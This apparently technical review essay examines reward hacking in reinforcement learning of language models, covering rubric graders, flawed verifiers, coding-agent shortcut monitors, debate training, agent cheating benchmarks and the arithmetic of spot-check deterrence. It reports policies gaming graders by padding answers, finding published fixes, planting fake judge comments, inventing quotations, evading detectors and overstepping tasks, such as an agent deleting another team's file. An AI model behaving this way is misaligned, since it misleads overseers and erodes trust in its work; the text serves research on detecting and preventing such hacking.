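Even the better grader could not make up for flaws in the rubric. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it judged by the rubric, but the same judges preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4% when they compared them without a rubric. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

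A possible reason is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things. In a sample of 12,956 criteria, 90.2% of the weight was for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for inclusion and fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%, for correctness and omission. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so a policy can gain by adding material. Answers became longer and contained more false claims. A grader that applied such a rubric perfectly would still reward most of those additions.

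Mahmoud and colleagues present this as a correlation and did not test whether adding criteria against false claims would reverse the decline. Their panel consists of language models, which agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other but may miss the same problems as the graders. The better grader helped by the rubric-free measure too, cutting the loss of overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science.

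### Measuring a verifier against an exact answer

If the independent judge is a model, nobody can be sure how much of a gap between its scores and the grader's comes from the grader and how much from the judge. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reduce this uncertainty by adding known biases to a grader so they can see when the policy begins to exploit those biases. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, remove it by using a task whose true score a program can compute.

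The task is to explain the decisions of a software gate, a set of rules that allows or blocks an action. The gate considers ten features, such as the tool requested and the user's role, which can combine in 124,416 ways. The policy, which has four billion parameters, has to say which features caused a decision. A set of features is sufficient if the decision would stay the same whatever values the other features took. A program can test every combination and so list all the smallest sufficient sets.

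Apart from small penalties for length and for stating the wrong decision, the true score is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the cited features that matter, and R is the share of a smallest sufficient set that the explanation cites. Suppose that three features carry the decision and the policy cites those three plus five irrelevant ones. Then R = 1, P = 3/8, and the score is 0.55. A verifier that asks only whether the cited features are sufficient would give this explanation full marks.

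Arunkumar and colleagues made seven flawed verifiers and, before any training, audited each on prepared explanations of known quality. They measured each verifier's selection error, which is the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. They also recorded whether it scored explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). Then they trained the same starting policy against each verifier for 150 steps while the program tracked the true score, which began at 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from runs with different random seeds.

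| Verifier used as the reward | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the cited features are sufficient | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only R, ignoring P | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
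| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 | 0.641 |
| Cannot tell three similar features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |

The policy clearly hacked the verifier that checked only for sufficiency. In the first run, the verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667, because the policy had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features without making them longer overall. The verifier that ignored P also led to padding. Both verifiers are optimistic, and both fail to penalize something the policy can easily do more of.

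The verifier that checked only the decision failed differently, by giving nearly every explanation the same reward. Nearly all of them stated the right decision, so 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. Random misreading weakened the signal but did not steer the policy towards any particular exploit. Two other flawed verifiers, one using outdated rules and the other a language model, did no clear harm, and both ranked explanations well even where their scores were inaccurate.

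Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with exact training, as

damage ≈ β × s × u.

Here s is the selection error on the gates used in training, and u is the share of steps on which the rewards within a group differ. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic verifiers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. The formula gives zero damage when the verifier ranks perfectly or when every reward is equal, though the policy can still drift in the second case.

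They fitted this formula after the first set of runs, and its constants did not hold when they rebuilt the experiment in different software. Training on sufficiency did harm in all ten new runs, and the harm exceeded two standard errors in seven. But it was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. So their audit can reveal the risk that an optimistic verifier will encourage padding, but it cannot yet predict how much harm the padding will do. It also requires explanations whose true quality is known, which are hard to obtain for fuzzy tasks.

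### Four rewards for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, studies four ways of judging coding agents. The first is a suite of tests for repairs to existing software. Some agents passed by finding the published repair instead of working one out. They did this in 4.32% of attempts at first, and those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Agents read through the project's history for hints in 21% of attempts, but those attempts passed slightly less often than average. By the growth rule, finding the published repair is the more worrying shortcut, even though it was rarer.

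The team added a monitor that reads the agent's full record of actions and reduces the reward for known shortcuts. A reviewing agent regularly searched new attempts for shortcuts the monitor did not yet cover. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed by using a monitored shortcut fell from 28.6% to 0.6%, while the share that passed without one rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. The ordinary pass rate, which counts both, fell from about 69% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the worse model. However, the same monitor both shaped the reward and decided which passes counted as clean, so passes that used a shortcut it missed would appear in the figures as an improvement.

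For web pages, the team first tried a language model that read the code and looked at screenshots. Training against it produced longer and longer code, which raised the model's score without a matching gain on test tasks. They replaced it with an interactive judge. A planner writes a list of clicks and other actions, a program carries them out in a real browser, and a model scores the recording against a rubric. With this judge, scores on test tasks were higher and code length stayed stable.

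The tests of the static, rubric-based judge also show that agreement with people on model rankings can be misleading. The judge's ranking of eight models correlated strongly with the human ranking, at 0.81 to 0.91, but it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of individual comparisons between two pages. Averaging over 671 tasks evens out many errors in the model ranking, but GRPO relies on comparing individual outputs.

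The third source of judgement was users. The team annotated 125,528 recorded sessions between engineers and a coding assistant, and trained the model to avoid whatever the engineers had rejected. This raised the success rate on an internal benchmark to 28.1%, from 14.8% with ordinary fine-tuning. The team chose not to turn the feedback into a learned reward model, because it expected a stronger policy to exploit any difference between what that model rewarded and what users wanted. The sessions were already recorded, so the policy also could not try new ways of fooling the users.

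The fourth verifier is an agent that inspects a whole program built from a written specification. It divides the specification into a checklist, writes its own tests and gives a score. Early versions read the code without running it, or repaired its bugs before grading it. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four programs 67.4% of the time, up from 57.9%, but still more detailed instructions lowered the rate to 59.6%. The verifier did better than random selection when used to filter training data.

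The Qwen Team's evidence supports the claim that the fixed rewards they tried developed problems and that repairing them helped. It doesn't establish their stronger conclusion, that no fixed reward can stay effective as a policy improves. Only the first two verifiers had a policy trained against them by reinforcement learning. In Huang and colleagues' work, one fixed verifier stayed effective for a whole training run, though the policy was small.

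### Debate as a training reward

The graders described so far work alone. In debate, a second player earns reward for showing the grader what is wrong with an output. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested whether this prevents hacking in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model supplies the reward. The researchers trained a policy model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a judge that stayed fixed throughout training. They used the correct answers only to measure the results.

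A round of debate works as follows:

1. One player, Alice, receives a problem, reasons in private and writes a visible solution with a final answer.
2. The other player, Bob, reads the problem and the visible solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
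4. Alice's reward is r, the share of the eight verdicts in Alice's favour, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six verdicts favour Alice, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25.
5. The training algorithm updates the policy, a single model that plays both roles under different prompts.

The hope is that a grader can confirm an error that has been pointed out more easily than it can find one unaided. Suppose that Alice's literature review reports a benefit that a study did not find. Bob can point to the relevant passage, so a grader that would never have read the whole study can check one paragraph. Bob also improves as Alice does, because both are the same model. Under the growth rule, good critiques lower the pass rate of exploits, but persuasive critiques of sound work lower the pass rate of honest answers, which helps exploits.

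Without Bob, Alice hacked the judge quickly. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. Alice learned to insert comments written to look as if they came from the judge or a critic. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

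With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the lone judge and a perfect check. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point gain over the lone judge, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

Some of this stability may be due to Alice's slower training. The researchers used a learning rate four times lower for debate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. A second experiment gives better evidence that the exchange itself helps. They weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty visible words. When it judged alone, its verdicts soon stopped reflecting which answers were right. Bob's critiques slowed this decline, and letting Alice write a rebuttal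 slowed it further.

Several hacks survived. With the normal judge, Alice still took unjustified shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed. Bob learned to quibble over wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem had to be real, and this sometimes won a few votes. Bob did this even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, because Bob was rewarded only for criticism. Against the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely said that Alice had misread the problem, and the judge often believed it. In rebuttals, Alice began writing in capital letters and making accusations.

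Debate also required a word limit on critiques. In early trials without one, Bob's critiques grew long and Bob won almost every round, because the judge favoured length. The researchers then penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. They think that debate training without such limits probably leads to hacking the judge by default. The drawback of the limits is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

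A more elaborate procedure does not necessarily help. Showing the judge two solutions side by side led to faster hacking than showing it one. Making Alice write in numbered steps lowered peak accuracy, and critics that did not train alongside Alice gave little or no benefit.

The most worrying result for harder tasks is that Bob, when trained with the correct answers, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge of the truth. A critic that can identify an error is of limited use if the judge cannot recognise a good argument. In mathematics the judge can at least try to work out the answer, but where human judgement is systematically wrong, the judge may share the mistake Bob is trying to expose. Kenton and colleagues have not tested debate in such cases.

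### How often released models cheat

Outsiders cannot repeat such experiments on the training runs of commercial models, but they can count how often the finished models cheat. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The benchmark covers 20 models and scores each by the share of its runs that involve cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The figures below for the Claude models and Grok come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA.

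| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These differences are too large to ignore when choosing an agent, and the low rates show that a capable model need not cheat often. The rates are much weaker evidence about why a model cheats, because the benchmark counts tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. Faisal describes a case in which an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file that another team was still using. Either training on a flawed grader or poor judgement about other people's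 files could produce that behaviour.

The setting also affects how often models cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, with 20,111 agents. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and saw an empty record of their teammates' submissions, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Nobody retrained the models between these conditions, so the same model can cheat at very different rates depending on what it has just seen.

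Measured rates of cheating also depend on how well it is detected. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating, and so plants detectable exploits in the tasks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor for its *Frontier AI Trends Report* and treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

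A low cheating rate could come from training with better graders, from later training against cheating, or from the model recognising the test and behaving well during it. Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the two differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one change. To isolate the grader's effect, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, changing only the grader, and run both on the same scenarios.

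## When is an imperfect verifier good enough to train on?

Models often improve when trained on an imperfect verifier's verdicts. Two studies from 2026 argue that training tolerates a good deal of verifier error, so a developer may gain little by paying for the most accurate verifier. The argument holds for random errors, but not for errors the policy can learn to cause.

### Why random errors mostly slow learning

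Suppose a verifier passes good outputs at rate g and bad ones at rate b, regardless of what else the outputs contain. It might pass a review on one reading and fail the same review on the next. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, good outputs earn g − b more than bad ones on average. With a perfect verifier this gap is 1. Errors shrink it, but training still favours good work as long as g is larger than b.

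The growth rule from the literature-review example gives the cost in training time:

good / bad = (starting ratio) × e^((g − b)t).

If 20% of reviews are good at the start, training with a perfect verifier raises that share to 90% at about t = 3.6. A verifier that passes 80% of good reviews and 30% of bad ones has a gap of 0.5 and takes twice as long. One that gives the wrong verdict 40% of the time has a gap of 0.2 and takes five times as long. At a 50% error rate, the gap is zero and the policy learns nothing. Above 50%, training favours bad reviews.

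The verifier with the gap of 0.5 is right about only 72% of reviews at the start, and most of the reviews it passes are bad. The grader in the earlier example started with 95% accuracy but did far more harm, because it had an exploit that passed more often than honest work. When errors are random, no bad review has a better chance of passing than a good one.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same result for GRPO. They call the gap J, and in their idealised model a positive J means that errors change the speed of learning but not the final result. When they trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial verifier errors, learning turned into unlearning where J crossed zero, as predicted.

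Real training runs, however, stop before the final result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, compares the scores from these Python experiments. The score was 20.8 with clean rewards. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most errors were false alarms and 14.6 when most were accepted errors. More training might close such a gap, but not if the developer, like many, also penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. The penalty then balances the weakened reward sooner, so the policy settles at a lower level.

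### How much random error did training tolerate?

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured the loss on short Python problems with three unit tests each. They trained Qwen3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, and rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed. To add errors, they sometimes swapped every pass and fail for all 16 programs the model had written for a problem, deciding again each time the problem came up. The scores below are from late in training and use the true test results on 90 other problems.

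| Groups with reversed verdicts | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.355 |

The untrained model scored 0.487, so with 30% of groups reversed the model still made 95% of the normal improvement. The estimates are fairly rough. With 20% reversed, the loss is 0.6 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

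Reversing a whole group is a mild error. If it happens 20% of the time, four groups push the model in the right direction for every one that pushes it in the opposite direction, and on average 60% of the signal remains. Reversing individual programs or tests did more damage. At a 10% error rate, the best score was 0.891 with reversed groups, 0.864 with reversed programs and 0.854 with reversed tests, compared with 0.900 with no errors.

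GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain part of this difference. When all 16 programs are correct and the verifier wrongly fails one, that program gets an advantage of nearly −4. If the verifier instead wrongly fails all 16, their rewards stay equal and the error has no effect. Real checkers' errors probably fall between these two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a maths checker whose mistakes on eight answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.53.

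The most striking example of tolerance to wrong rewards in their review comes from Lv and colleagues, who reversed the rewards on 40% of maths questions. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% under clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed, which the simple calculation does not predict.

Plesner and colleagues then replaced the artificial errors with real ones by having a language model read each program and predict whether it would pass its tests. The policy's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge but only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, well below the peak of 0.817 that policies reached with 40% of groups reversed. The smaller judge's rewards kept rising while the true score fell. The researchers did only one run per judge and did not identify an exploit, but random errors alone would not produce that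 pattern.

### Cheap graders for professional questions

A second study, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026), tested real graders on open-ended work. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on medical questions from HealthBench and on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a similar collection with expert rubrics. They screened 52 language models as graders and selected 12 to use in training. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) served as the reference. The researchers measured how often each cheap grader agreed with these three on individual criteria, and also used them to score the trained policies.

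These are some of the results for the policy with eight billion parameters on a mixture of hard and ordinary medical questions:

| Grader used for training | Agreement with the reference models | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86% | 0.42 |
| GPT oss 20B | 84% | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.20 | 78% | 0.46 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76% | 0.11 |
| Ministral 14B | 73% | 0.41 |
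| LFM2 24B | 49% | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.33 |

Gemma 4 26B disagreed with the reference models on more than a fifth of the criteria and still produced one of the best policies. Averaged across the three subjects, policies trained with it scored one point out of 100 below those trained with the best available grader. Grading 1,000 medical answers with Gemma cost $0.45, compared with $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6. Choosing the cheapest grader that met an accuracy threshold saved more money but lowered scores by 2.7 points on average, and on the medical mixture, training achieved only 46% of the possible improvement.

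A rubric can tolerate so much error partly because it combines many small verdicts. Suppose one answer meets 10 of 15 equally weighted criteria and another meets 5. A grader that errs at random on one criterion in five will still rank the better answer first about 91% of the time, counting a tie as half. A single verdict on a whole answer has no other verdicts to offset its errors. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which training with judges that were at most 81% accurate left a policy worse than before, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Random errors at those rates would only have slowed learning, so the weaker judges' mistakes probably followed a pattern.

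The same is probably true of Qwen3 8B, the worst grader in the table. It agreed with the reference models more often than Ministral 14B did, yet training with it cut the policy's score to a third of its starting value, and the researchers could not find the cause. LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were close to guessing, barely changed this policy but ruined a smaller one with 1.7 billion parameters, whose answers shrank from 808 tokens (short pieces of text) to about one. Measuring agreement before training would have identified LFM2 24B as a bad grader, but not Qwen3 8B.

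### Errors that the policy can trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built verifiers with known flaws to find out which kinds of error harm training. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that a program can mark exactly. With exact marking, the models improved from about 20% correct to almost 90%. They call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The probability of a systematic error depends on something else about the question or the output, such as its format or a keyword.

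Random errors delayed learning, as expected, and so did systematic rejection of correct answers. One verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first meant nearly all correct answers. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, while an OLMo model inserted repetitive words that confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic.

Consistently accepting the same kind of wrong answer had more lasting effects. One verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 it was passing almost everything, so the rewards no longer varied and the model stopped improving. Two other verifiers accepted any output that contained a particular word. Accuracy levelled off at 64% when the word was "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it was "python".

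The two words had different effects because the models learned the habits that went with them. An output that began with "Certainly!" usually went on to solve the problem properly. An output that mentioned Python contained code the model couldn't run, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a trigger:

C = the average, over outputs that contain the trigger, of the advantage a perfect verifier would give them.

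Training usually reached a plateau when the trigger was common and had a positive C, such as "certainly". Common triggers with a negative C, such as "python", caused collapse. Rare triggers with a negative C tended to disappear, because the models seldom produced them while correct answers constantly earned reward. This last result may not carry over to larger runs, because each experiment sampled about 128,000 outputs, and a run with 100 million attempts would give a rare trigger far more chances to appear.

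The researchers removed half the accepted range of the verifier that accepted close answers, so that it accepted wrong answers only on one side of the true value. The new verifier made strictly fewer mistakes on any given set of outputs, but it trained worse models, probably because it pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimation. Gupta and Joshi describe another variant, in which a trigger worked only half the time and the policy did not exploit it. The growth rule predicts this when honest work passes more often than the trigger does.

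Gupta and Joshi use these distinctions to explain why some studies find verifier errors harmless and others find them destructive. The examples in this table apply their three categories to the literature-review grader.

| Kind of error | Example | Usual effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The same review passes on one reading and fails on the next | Slower learning, and a lower final score if training is short |
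| Systematic, but the policy cannot trigger it | The rubric for one question treats a discredited study as essential | A limited or gradual loss |
| Triggerable | Invented findings make any review look complete | A plateau or collapse |

The policy cannot trigger the error in the second row because it does not choose the question. Flawed software tests often behave this way. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained three families of models on programming tasks whose tests let some faulty programs through. The flaw inflated the training reward by about eight points but left accuracy on other tasks almost unchanged. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow in any family, probably because each set of tests had its own gaps, so a bug that passed on one task would not help the policy on the next. The average still hid a problem, since close to half of the undeserved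 reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks.

These errors do more harm when they match mistakes the model already makes. Gupta and Joshi summarise an experiment in which Zhu and Kang put the model's own wrong answers into the answer key. Accuracy across five maths tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong, and by 9.8 points when the researchers replaced all of it. Methods that correct for random errors did not help, even when given the true error rate.

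### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to see

The calculation for random errors also assumes that g and b stay fixed while the policy improves. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt this in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 language models solve problems and judge one another's solutions without an answer key. On maths problems, the judge Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B.

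The weaker models often contradicted themselves or made obvious mistakes. The stronger models' wrong solutions were more consistent: they made an early mistake, then reasoned coherently from it to the wrong answer. If the judge passed 95% of correct solutions by both models, the gap g − b would fall from 0.63 for the weaker model to 0.12 for the stronger one, and learning would be about five times slower. This would happen even if no policy had learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

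A better judge may not solve the problem. When the solutions came from strong models, GPT-4o helped little more than a model with seven billion parameters. But Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one through training. Gupta and Joshi point out that nobody has directly measured the extent of any such decline during reinforcement learning. A trusted answer key should limit the decline, because the judge then only has to compare answers.

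### Where the optimistic results plausibly apply

Neither of the optimistic studies tested whether training would exploit a flaw that the evaluation also misses. In the coding study, the artificial errors were random by design, and Plesner and colleagues state that they did not model persistent blind spots. In the study of cheap graders, the reference models scored the policies with the same kind of rubric used for the reward. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run, the judges preferred the untrained policy when they judged without the rubric. Plesner and colleagues did not run this comparison. Answers to the legal and financial questions grew to nearly the 5,000-token limit with every grader, and we can't tell from the scores whether the extra length was useful.

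Using three reference models reduces the risk of a shared blind spot less than it might seem. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which nine leading judges provided about as much independent information as two, and another in which policies trained against one judge learned to write in ways that also fooled the evaluation judge. Two people checked 50 of Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts in the cheap-grader study and found no errors, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%.

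The study also never trained a policy on the reference models' own verdicts, so "good enough" means close to the best grader it tested. All of the graders might fall well short of an accurate reward. The policies were small and the training runs were short, which limited the policies' opportunity to find exploits.

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21 points on a maths test when trained with random rewards, compared with 29 with correct ones. Researchers disagree about why, and one explanation is that the model had already seen the test. Improvement under a noisy reward is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless other models improve too.

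The results plausibly extend to tasks that are laborious to check, provided that experts can break the work into many criteria and a grader can judge each one from the output itself. For a literature review, the criteria might include whether it covers a list of known studies, gives their sample sizes and mentions conflicting results. A cheap grader that sometimes misjudges these points would probably be good enough.

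The policy can exploit an imperfect check of whether a review reports its studies correctly, because it can invent a finding for any question and an invented finding can pass every time.

The optimistic results are even weaker evidence that an imperfect verifier is good enough for hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human mistakes are systematic by definition. Mistakes tied to particular questions resemble those in the answer key that repeated the model's own errors. If a certain style of argument reliably persuades the judges, the policy can learn to use it on every question.

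## Why are spot checks not enough to set a reward?

The strong verifier can catch some of the errors that the policy can trigger. In the literature-review case, the expert could read some of the reviews that the grader passes and take the reward away from any that misreport a study. A few dozen readings would give a rough estimate of how often the passed reviews misreport a study, but changing what training favours usually takes many more readings, and often a penalty heavier than losing the reward.

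### The arithmetic of deterrence

In the running example, honest reviews pass the grader 80% of the time and exploiting reviews always pass, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. Suppose the expert checks each accepted review with probability p. The check catches an exploiting review with probability d, its detection rate, and wrongly flags an honest one with probability f. A flagged review loses L from its reward.

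An exploiting review now earns 1 − pdL on average. An honest review faces the expert only if the grader passes it, so it earns 0.8 − 0.8pfL. Honest work earns more than the exploit when

pL(d − 0.8f) > 0.2.

The right-hand side is the lead that the grader gives the exploit, and the left-hand side is how much of that lead the spot checks remove.

| Accepted reviews checked (p) | Exploits caught (d) | Honest reviews flagged (f) | Penalty must exceed (L) |
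|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 100% | 0 | 4 |
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 40 |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 67 |
| 5% | 10% | 12.5% | no penalty works |

With a penalty of 1, which cancels the reward for a pass, even an expert who never errs has to check more than a fifth of all accepted reviews. If a training run produces 100,000 accepted reviews and each takes a day to read, this is about 80 years of work for one person. Checking 5% would take 20 years, but the net reward for a caught review would then have to be below −3. If the expert also missed nine in ten exploits, it would have to be below −39.

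Checks that don't meet the condition only delay the exploit. If a perfect check cancels the reward on 10% of accepted reviews, the exploit's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.1, and exploiting reviews become as common as honest ones at about t = 30 instead of t = 15.

When d is no greater than 0.8f, no penalty helps, because the checks lower the average reward for honest reviews at least as much as for exploiting ones. In practice d has to exceed f, because reviews that fail the grader earn 0 and nobody checks them, so a heavy penalty can make a bad review that fails earn more on average than an honest one that passes. At the penalty where honest and exploiting reviews earn the same on average, both earn 0.8(d − f)/(d − 0.8f), which is above zero only if d exceeds f, meaning the expert flags exploits more often than honest work.

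A single detection rate also doesn't show that some exploits are harder to catch than others. Suppose the expert checks a quarter of accepted reviews, raises no false alarms and cancels the reward of any review caught. When checking, the expert catches 90% of reviews that invent studies, but only 10% of those that overstate the results of real studies. Inventing a study then earns 0.775 on average, less than the 0.8 for honest work, so training makes it less common. Overstating a result earns 0.975. Even if only one review in 10,000 overstates results at the start, when one in five is honest, such reviews become as common as honest ones at about t = 43, because ln(0.2/0.0001)/0.175 ≈ 43. If the expert checked 5% of reviews and caught 1% of the exploits among them, the penalty would have to exceed 400 to make the exploit earn less than honest work.

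*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) reaches a similar result for agents facing tasks they are not confident they can solve. In its model, penalizing detected cheating makes concealed cheating better for the agent than open cheating whenever the benefit of being detected less often outweighs the effort of concealment. A penalty larger than the reward can stop this, but only if the monitor catches concealed cheating sufficiently more often than it raises false alarms. In one example, the penalty had to be more than 8.7 times the reward.

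In *hacktrace* (2026), code-writing models cheated in 82% to 91% of their passing programs after ordinary GRPO training. When the reward included a penalty from a detector that used only word frequencies, the policy learned to evade the detector. A detector that used a wider range of features held cheating to 1.2% of passes over 240 training steps.

### How a trained policy differs from a calculating offender

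Economists have studied the same trade-off in criminal law. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of an essay from 1968, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the time and resources on something else. If Y is the offender's gain and U measures how much the offender values an outcome, the expected utility of the offence is

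p·U(Y − L) + (1 − p)·U(Y).

An offender who is neutral about risk responds only to the product of p and L. Society then spends least by catching very few offenders and punishing them severely, because policing costs money and a larger fine costs little. Becker suggests that this is why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries combined harsh punishments with a low chance of conviction. Experienced judges tend to believe that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In the model, that would be true only if offenders like risk.

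A developer could also satisfy the deterrence condition by checking very few reviews and making the penalty enormous, because the condition depends only on the product pL. But a person can respond to a threat before anyone carries it out, whereas the training algorithm responds only to rewards for outputs that the policy has produced. Suppose the expert checks one accepted review in 1,000 and the penalty is 250, which satisfies the condition for a perfect check. If ten reviews in a batch of 1,000 exploit the grader, the expert will catch one on average every hundred batches. In almost all the other batches, training makes the exploit more likely. When the expert does catch one, a single huge penalty falls on whatever wording that review happened to use.

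GRPO's division by the standard deviation further limits the penalty's effect. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that in a group of K outputs no advantage can fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −3.75 for a group of 16. Suppose that 13 of 16 reviews pass and the expert catches one of them. The caught review's advantage is −3.46 if the penalty is 4 and −3.75 if the penalty is 40, so a penalty ten times larger has only 8% more effect. As the penalty grows, the advantages of the other 15 reviews all approach +0.25, including those of any exploiting reviews that the expert did not read. The fourfold penalty in the table above may still be practical, but the fortyfold one would not have its intended effect.

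Becker's theory requires offenders to have some idea of their chances, but not perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". A policy needs no such idea, because training can favour an exploit that the check misses even if the policy does not represent the check at all. A reward-seeking model is closer to Becker's offender, because it may work out what the checks cover. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested how well language models respond to the incentives that checks create. The models chose between truthful and distorted reports under two rules, one rewarding truthful reports and the other rewarding omissions. When the prompt listed each report's expected payoff, the models almost always chose the report with the highest payoff. When it described only the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it had the highest payoff.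 These models were therefore poor at working out the incentives themselves, but the experiment did not train them under either rule.

### What the training record cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that no method of studying the training run itself can guarantee finding the exploits, so a developer cannot rely on one to avoid expensive expert readings. The proof holds even when the developer has a complete record of the run: every prompt, output and verdict, along with all the policy's weights, probabilities and gradients at every step.

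The proof compares two possible worlds. In the literature-review case, every review that the grader passes is accurate in the first world, while in the second some of the same reviews misreport their studies. The worlds differ only in what the studies contain, and the grader never reads the studies. Because the grader, the starting policy and all random choices are the same, at the first step the policy writes the same reviews, the grader gives the same verdicts, and the algorithm makes the same update. Every later step matches for the same reason. The two records are therefore identical, so any alarm that the developer computes from the record goes off in both worlds or in neither, and its chance of detecting real exploits equals its chance of a false alarm.

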